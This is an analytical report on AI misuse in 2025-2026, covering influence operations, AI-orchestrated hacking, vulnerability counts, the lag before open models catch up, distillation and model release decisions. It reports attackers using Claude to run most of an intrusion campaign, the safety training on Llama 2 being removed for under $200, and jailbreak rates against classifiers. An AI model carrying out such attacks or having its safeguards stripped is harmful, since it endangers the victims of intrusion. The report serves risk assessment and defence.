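| A Russian front organisation in Latin America | 5 | False claims that led to fact-checks and official denials |

Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* says the third operation built more infrastructure than influence. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had banned the accounts behind the fourth operation. This was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at Category 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

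The Russian operators ran a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented person named Mia Clark. They recruited staff in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for. As Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, these employees seem to have researched and written much of the published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but they used it mainly to write progress reports to an unknown superior.

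The Category 5 rating therefore describes the reach of the whole operation, and AI may have contributed only a small part of that. Some of the evidence for the operation's success comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, which they had reason to exaggerate. The fact-checks and official denials are better evidence because they came from outsiders.

OpenAI banned a group of Iranian accounts at the same time. The operators had used seven fake journalist identities to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets over about 15 months. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. ChatGPT helped them improve the articles and write pitches to editors, but a couple of human writers could have managed the six or seven articles a month. The operators also generated batches of social media comments. These were closer to the mass-produced propaganda that OpenAI had feared in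 2019, but they got few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* concludes that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. In an earlier news story carried by LAist, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that producing text easily doesn't bring a large audience, because a propagandist still has to get the text in front of people in a way that seems credible, and AI doesn't help much with that. This also explains why most of these campaigns reached few people, even though AI can be so persuasive in experiments, where researchers supply the audience.

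### AI-assisted hacking

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld (2025), a security news site, reports that the group attacked about 30 organisations (technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies) and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers got into only a small number of these organisations.

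This was six months after the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, had judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. The campaign came close to proving that forecast wrong, but people still did 10% to 20% of the work. It is harder to say how much harm Claude added, because a state-sponsored group could have attacked some of these targets without it, and Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how many break-ins it made possible.

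A year later, such tools had reached ordinary criminals. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Security testers built these frameworks to check their clients' defences. Attackers reportedly used the most popular one, Artex, in a recent break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

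The NCSC stressed that these attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and that the frameworks give a typical attacker no ability they couldn't have had before. But the frameworks search faster and more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. In 2019, OpenAI made a similar argument about cheap propaganda. The frameworks are noisy, so defenders can easily detect them, though the NCSC warned that future versions may be stealthier.

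Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, British officials were still saying that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes that assessment from the launch of the NCSC's annual review. The two statements are compatible because the review covers the year to the end of August, while the later warning is about attacks since September. A criminal with Artex also doesn't need a newly discovered flaw, and can instead use a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection.

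### Counting software flaws

There are better figures for software flaws than for most kinds of misuse. Each publicly recorded flaw gets an identifier called a CVE, and several organisations list the flaws that attackers have used.

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 for all of 2026, and DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September* (2026) notes that the total passed that forecast in September. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

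The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck. The total number of flaws rose from 48,150 in 2025 to 100,222 in ten and a half months of 2026, so the number exploited would have roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. The monthly rate would be about 2.4 times that of 2025.

Direct counts of exploited flaws show smaller increases:

| Who counted | Flaws published | Flaws exploited |
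|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, with a steady 1.4% | About twice as many as in 2025 | About twice as many |
| Cisco Talos, a security research group | Up 105% on a year earlier | Up 37% |
| Google | 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August | 18 a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025 |

The Talos figures, reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026), imply that the exploited share of vulnerabilities fell by about a third. This contradicts VulnCheck's finding that the share held steady. Google's count of exploited flaws rose by about 71%, although a subheading in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the increase at almost 100%.

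These organisations use different lists. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, while Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, has 674 for the same months. By design, Zero Day Clock does not report exploited flaws as a share of published ones. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which raises the number of published flaws without giving attackers anything new. The exploited share of recent flaws will also rise over time, as attackers use more of them and investigators notice. Growth in the number of exploited flaws is therefore a better measure than the share, and that growth is probably between a third and 100%.

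The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure harm, since one flaw might affect a single company or ten thousand. Growth in that number also doesn't show how much AI contributed, because attackers were already exploiting more than a hundred flaws a year before the surge, by Google's count.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) separates zero-days, which attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, from flaws that are already public. Zero-days rose only from eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 2.5 already-public flaws a month in 2025 and seven in 2026, nearly three times as many. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which reveals what the patch fixed. If so, attackers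 have gained more from the many published fixes than from finding flaws themselves.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Published flaws have often already been repaired, so a rising count can be good news. Before June 2026 Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, of which attackers had exploited three and one respectively. The NCSC had predicted this surge in repairs. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported.

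Smaller projects are having more trouble keeping up. Through Project Glasswing, its programme of restricted access to Mythos models, Anthropic looks for flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers, the often unpaid programmers who look after it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares Anthropic's figures with VulnCheck's criticism of them. By 2 November the numbers were:

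| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) compares that number with 4,866 other flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which makes the fixed share about 4%. Anthropic's count of 629 fixes, which includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report, raises the share to 12%. By either count, maintainers had not patched most of the reported flaws after seven months. These figures exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own software, so the programme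 as a whole has probably fixed many more.

Human attention limits how quickly flaws get fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger and only 15 fixes. The company says human review is the step that holds up the process, and it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't had time to report. Maintainers then have to check the reports again. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one minor flaw. Of 34 later reports, the project rejected 19 and rated six as low severity, and nine are still waiting. Better checking seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that tests every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports.

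VulnCheck also argues that Mythos's findings can't be very dangerous, since attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. The usual exploitation rate of 1.4% would predict about six, though the difference could easily be chance. Anthropic reported these flaws to people who could repair them, so the low count may simply mean that the programme is working. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong.

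More worryingly, the ledger listed over 1,600 findings as duplicates by November, up from two in September. Some of the increase may come from record cleanup. But if someone else found the same flaw independently, an attacker could have too, and each month without a patch gives attackers more time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. Maintainers will have to work much faster to meet it.

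### Misuse that nobody records

Threat reports cover only the misuse that companies detect, and the people they catch may be the careless ones. OpenAI learned a lot about the Russian operation because its operators wrote their internal reports in ChatGPT. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that these internal reports exposed campaigns nobody had previously tied to Russia. An operator who wrote them in an ordinary word processor would have revealed much less. For Focus Lens News, OpenAI could rate the public posts but had too little evidence to judge the operation's covert work.

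Nobody monitors an open-weight model that runs on an attacker's own computer. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the new attacks largely to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission. If misuse moves from ChatGPT to open models, OpenAI's reports will show less misuse even though the total hasn't fallen. Victims' reports are a useful check, but victims usually can't tell which model the attacker used.

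Companies choose which misuse cases to publish. Publishing a case can show that a company is vigilant or that its models are powerful, but it can also embarrass the company or teach attackers how to avoid detection. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists one threat-group code for Anthropic's report of November 2025 and 37 for the company's general misuse report of September 2026. The difference could reflect more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Case counts would be more useful if companies also published how many accounts they had checked and how they chose the cases.

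### The delay between an ability and its misuse

OpenAI warned about propaganda in 2019, about four years before the Russian site began using AI in 2023. Hackers have been faster, with ten months between Anthropic's disclosure that a state-sponsored group had automated most of an attack and the start of the wider rise that the NCSC described. During those months, somebody had to build or adapt the frameworks, models had to become cheap enough, and criminals had to hear about them.

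Defenders with early access were even faster. Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026, and the count of flaws at Microsoft, a partner, began rising sharply in June. Other models may account for some of the increase.

AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete doubles every eight months. At that rate, frontier models can complete tasks 2.4 times as long as models from ten months earlier could. If criminals are ten months behind the frontier, a developer can learn from today's attacks what criminals can do with models from ten months ago, but very little about what they could do with the model it is about to release.

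### Two readings of the low harm

So far the observed harm is small compared with what many people warned of, possibly because models add little to what criminals and propagandists could already do. Most influence operations reach few people, Russia's most successful one relied on human researchers, and hackers mostly exploit weaknesses that organisations should have fixed years ago. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported VulnCheck's view that AI was, for now, more useful for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the old code, which would leave software safer.

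The other explanation is that the harm is delayed, hidden or temporarily held back. Developers restrict the strongest models, attackers are still learning to use the weaker ones, and some of what they do goes unrecorded. The rise in exploited flaws and the NCSC's warning about attacks since September are what one would expect early on. In that case, a developer that relaxed its restrictions because little harm had occurred would remove one of the reasons harm had been limited.

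For propaganda, the first explanation is more convincing. Observers found minimal misuse of GPT-2 in the months after its release, but that was too short a period to prove much. Propagandists have now had seven years and very capable models, and getting an audience is still their main problem. For hacking, the record is too short to be reassuring. Cheap attack frameworks have been in wide use for only a few months, and the models that can complete the hardest test attacks are even newer. The NCSC expects an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months and, according to *Cyber chief* (2026), AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

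## How soon others match a withheld model

Withholding a model keeps its abilities from attackers only until they can get an equally capable one elsewhere. Another company may have one very soon. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%.

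The restriction on Mythos Preview still had some use, because OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 behind safeguards and can ban users. Attackers would gain more from a comparable model with open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's committee on China, estimates that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

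Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, so open models now lag closed ones by about as long as Chinese developers lag American ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, calculated the lag for all open models and for Chinese ones alone, and the two were almost the same from mid-2024 onward.

### Measurements of the lag

Most of the recent estimates come from three organisations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists that institute's figures since early 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 and then published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). (Z.ai is a Beijing company also known as Zhipu.) AISI published its first estimate in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

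| Who measured, and when | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the leading models | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
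| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The simplest way to calculate a lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model and subtract the release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method to match GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index, with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index, and the 3.4-month lag did not show when an open model would reach that score.

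CAISI combines many tests into one scale using nearly the same formula as Epoch AI's index, but applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old.

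The LessWrong analysis instead sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the lag between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

All these methods rely on past lags. A threshold that only closed models have crossed does not count towards the average, even though it may turn out to have the longest lag. A developer with an unusually strong model needs to know how long that model's lead will last. Past lags are a reliable guide only if rivals can match the latest jump as fast as they matched earlier ones. AISI cautioned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

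### One model, several lags

By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3. The developer reported that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The committee concluded that policymakers could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in hacking.

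Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 lags the best closed models by six to seven months, which puts it at the level of those from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. This is less alarming than the American developer's finding, but both can be right, because Epoch AI averages over several hacking benchmarks and the developer was describing one skill.

Tests of earlier models show how much the lag varies between skills. In June, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Mythos at finding software flaws, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. That was a lag of about two months. But on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%.

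Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similarly uneven record in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in a public test of web programming. A week later, AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them at hacking. It completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it never gained full control of the target program on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

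### Why benchmarks may understate the lag

V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, compared with eight months in CAISI's tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them were not public.

A developer can unintentionally train on a public benchmark's questions, or on very similar ones, which raises the score more than it improves the model's other work. On SWE-bench Verified, the public set of software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% in CAISI's tests and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a secret test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. It speculates that the lag on real work is longer still, because large closed developers have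 more business customers and learn from their feedback.

Some errors make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The comparison also overstates how useful closed models are to attackers. CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for their capability tests, which ordinary customers can't do. So an open model that is six months behind in these tests may still be the most useful one an attacker can get.

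It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for hacking through most of 2025, and its July figure was shorter. But the LessWrong analysis found that the general lag had grown since January 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four. Progress on Epoch AI's index has also sped up since April 2024, so a four-month lag now covers about as much progress as nearly eight months did before.

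### How rivals catch up without copying a model

Published research helps rivals match a withheld model sooner. Two students used OpenAI's paper to rebuild GPT-2 within six months of its announcement. Even partial disclosure can help. OpenAI did not publish o1's training recipe, but it showed that reinforcement learning produced large gains, and DeepSeek released a comparable open model about four months later.

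Better algorithms then reduce the computing that rivals need. Ho and colleagues estimated this effect by assuming that a model's capability depends on its training compute as follows:

C = k × log F + b

- C is the model's capability.
- F is its training compute.
- k is how much capability rises with more compute.
- b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, which gives a factor of about six. Over 18 months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 6^1.5, or about 15. A rival could therefore use about 7 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model trained 18 months earlier with 10²⁶.

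The sixfold figure is very uncertain because the estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and each family yields a different value.

| Family used to estimate k | Yearly saving | Saving over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5-fold | 11-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20-fold | 89-fold |

Allowing for statistical error, the yearly saving in compute could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. For example, if a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, a fifteenfold saving in compute over 18 months would become a 24-fold saving in money. Running a model gets cheaper too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

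At the sixfold rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 15 months to catch up. A rival would need 55% of the leader's compute to lag by four months, or 30% to lag by eight. If Chinese developers have much less than that, either algorithms are improving faster than sixfold a year or something else is helping them. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so it doesn't include what rivals gain by training on a stronger model's answers.

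### The dispute over distillation

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies often use this technique to make smaller versions of their own models. A rival that distills a stronger model doesn't have to work out good solutions to hard problems, because the stronger model has already produced them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Just Security, a national security law site, puts the scale at more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. That level of use would be easy to miss among millions of ordinary customers.

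In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation. The advisory lists which American models each company used and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports.

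Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, and TechRadar quotes its statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". In the Reuters report, an American official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

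Both sides of this dispute have an interest in the answer, since American companies would like protection from cheaper competitors and Chinese companies would like credit for their engineering. CyberScoop reports that the six companies used billions of tokens, but even DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion in 2022, so distillation can't have supplied most of what the Chinese models know. It could still have contributed a lot to the later stages of training, where a modest number of well-solved problems can greatly improve a model's programming or hacking.

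Rivals can't distill a model they have no access to, but most of the measured lags concern closed models that anyone could pay to use. The more rivals rely on distillation to catch up, the more a withheld model's lead should outlast these lags. Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits lasted about five months, no longer than usual, which is some evidence that withholding a model doesn't slow rivals down much. But GPT-5.5 was on sale for most of that time, and rivals could have learned from it instead.

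American efforts to stop distillation may provide better evidence. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios doubts that companies relying on distillation can keep up as detection improves. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag may grow to as much as nine months. But the US is also restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so a longer lag alone wouldn't show which measure had worked.

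### Leaks and theft

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need to develop a matching model. Weights can also leak by accident or through a single dishonest recipient, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that withholding Mythos Preview made its weights a more attractive target.

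The measured lags are almost no help in estimating the risk of theft, since they come from models that rivals trained themselves. A forecast has to include the chance of theft separately. It should also account for who would steal the model, because a government may keep it secret, while a leak to the internet gives everyone access at once.

### What a model gains after its release

Users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its developer has finished testing it. The easiest is to let it work for longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. At the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. The gain is somewhat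 inflated because the researchers reran only the failed tasks, so the model's score could rise but not fall.

Even the wording of a prompt can affect a model's test scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without Z.ai's recommended prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

Further training can change a model much more. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". If the American developer's comparison with Mythos Preview is right, this training raised the model's exploit score from less than half of Mythos Preview's to roughly the same level. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 was accurate for the model as it stood, but anyone with enough money and skill could have trained the published weights further in the same way.

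People also build new tools around a model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's programmers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 per release.

A developer that publishes weights has to anticipate such methods before release. It should at least test the model with a large token budget and after training it for the dangerous task, then assume that others will do somewhat better over the following year or two.

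### How long the adaptation buffer is

The lag before others match a withheld model sets an upper limit on the adaptation buffer. For hacking in 2026, that limit has been roughly four to seven months for most abilities and about two months for finding flaws. Defenders get the whole period only if they receive the model, or at least a warning, on the first day.

Rivals that delay their own releases can slightly lengthen the time before a withheld model is matched. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected partners tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (Baptista and Chen, Reuters).

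Whether a five-month delay is enough depends on who is defending. Software makers take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, so a large company with early access can find and repair many of the worst flaws in its software before attackers have a similar model. After seven months, the volunteers who maintain open-source programs had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The delay helps them only if someone also pays for more people to do the repairs.

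For some other harms, open models have already caught up. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, gives DeepSeek-R1's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 38.6%, against a human average of 22.6%. Anyone has been able to download R1 since January 2025. A developer would therefore gain no time by withholding a new model merely because it answers such questions better than a typical virologist. To justify withholding it, the developer would need to show that the model can do something more dangerous that no open model can. Withholding a model would not delay propaganda either, since open models already write convincing text and propagandists mostly lack an audience.

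If a new model did pass that test in biology, a six-month lag would still be short compared with the time needed to prepare. Suppose governments needed three years to make every seller of synthetic DNA screen its orders. Withholding the model would cover the first six months of that work. For the remaining two and a half years, people could get the same help from another developer's model.

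## Release decisions from GPT-3 to the restricted models of 2026

After GPT-2, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its best models and sold access to them as a hosted service, while Meta gave its own weights away. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google again withheld their strongest models, or those models' most dangerous abilities, from the general public. They had far better measurements of what their models could do than OpenAI had in 2019, but by the end of 2026 their decisions depended mainly on how well filters could stop people from misusing the dangerous abilities.

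### GPT-3, LLaMA and GPT-4

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), includes a short threat analysis. The company had monitored forums where people discussed misusing GPT-2 and found a few experiments but no successful misuse. Professional threat analysts saw little reason for state-backed groups to invest in language models yet, because the models' output was hard to control and nobody had shown that it was much better than what the groups already had. When OpenAI asked people to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

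OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected programmers in June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. It said that it could not easily predict how people would use the model, and that a hosted service let it start small and cut off harmful users. Hosting the model was a good choice, since much of the misuse OpenAI later found was of kinds it had not expected to be common. Refusing to release GPT-3 at all would have delayed access to a model of its size by roughly two years, because BigScience, a research collaboration, published BLOOM, an open model of the same size, in July 2022.

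In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. It had tested the model for bias, toxic language and false statements, but not for how much it would help a criminal. About a week later, somebody posted the weights publicly online. Meta published Llama 2 openly in July 2023, after training it to refuse harmful requests, and by October researchers had undone that training in one version for less than $200. Vetting people gives little protection if each of them gets a copy of the weights. The trusted-access programmes of 2026 mostly keep the model on the developer's or a cloud company's computers.

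Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters how the timing and style of the launch would affect the race between AI companies. According to the GPT-4 system card (2023), they predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 after eight months of safety work, without the additional six-month delay. It did not publish the size of the predicted effects, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecast should have changed the decision. Nobody can check the forecast, because GPT-4 was launched only once and there is no alternative launch to compare.

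### Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. The company had not established that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but for the first time it could not rule this out, partly because people using the model in the small trial wrote much better weapons plans. Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous biology.

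The extra protection had little effect on ordinary users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a research version of the filter on an earlier model. It cut the success rate of attempted jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. If refusals are a fair measure of lost benefit, the filter prevented about 95% of the harm and lost less than half a percent of the benefit. That is a targetedness ratio of about 250, compared with 1 for withholding the model.

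Active Site's laboratory trial later found no significant benefit to novices from models of that generation, even with safety filters off. Anthropic may therefore have taken this precaution early, but a filter with such small downsides would be worth having even if the chance of serious harm were small.

OpenAI could not rely on a filter for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025, so it tried to find out before release how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning to make the model as good as they could at answering questions about creating biological threats, with a web browser to help, and at solving hacking exercises.

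After this training, gpt-oss still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below high risk. It scored slightly higher in biology than the best open models already available, but did not advance hacking capabilities. OpenAI concluded that it could publish the weights.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with what was already public measures marginal risk directly, and is a much better test than asking the finished model harmful questions and counting its refusals. The result still depends on how much skill and computing the testers put in. Because the comparison covers only what was public at the time, it is also open to the "boiling frog" problem, in which successive releases could each add little risk but together add a lot.

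### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

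Older models could also find software flaws. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the components of an attack and join them into a complete one. It combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched when Anthropic published its technical assessment, so an attacker with the same model could have found and used them.

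Anthropic measured the model's ability but did not estimate how many attacks a public release would cause. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's concern that the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Unlike OpenAI's 2019 list of misuses, this concern had a date attached, but no probability.

Anthropic was more specific about how soon others would catch up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months. Its closest rival, OpenAI, had already caught up on one measure in April, when GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert hacking tasks. By September, an open-weight Chinese model reportedly built exploits about as well. The forecast may still prove about right for many companies.

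### What defenders did with early access

The first partners in Project Glasswing included Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered the roughly 50 participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

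The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

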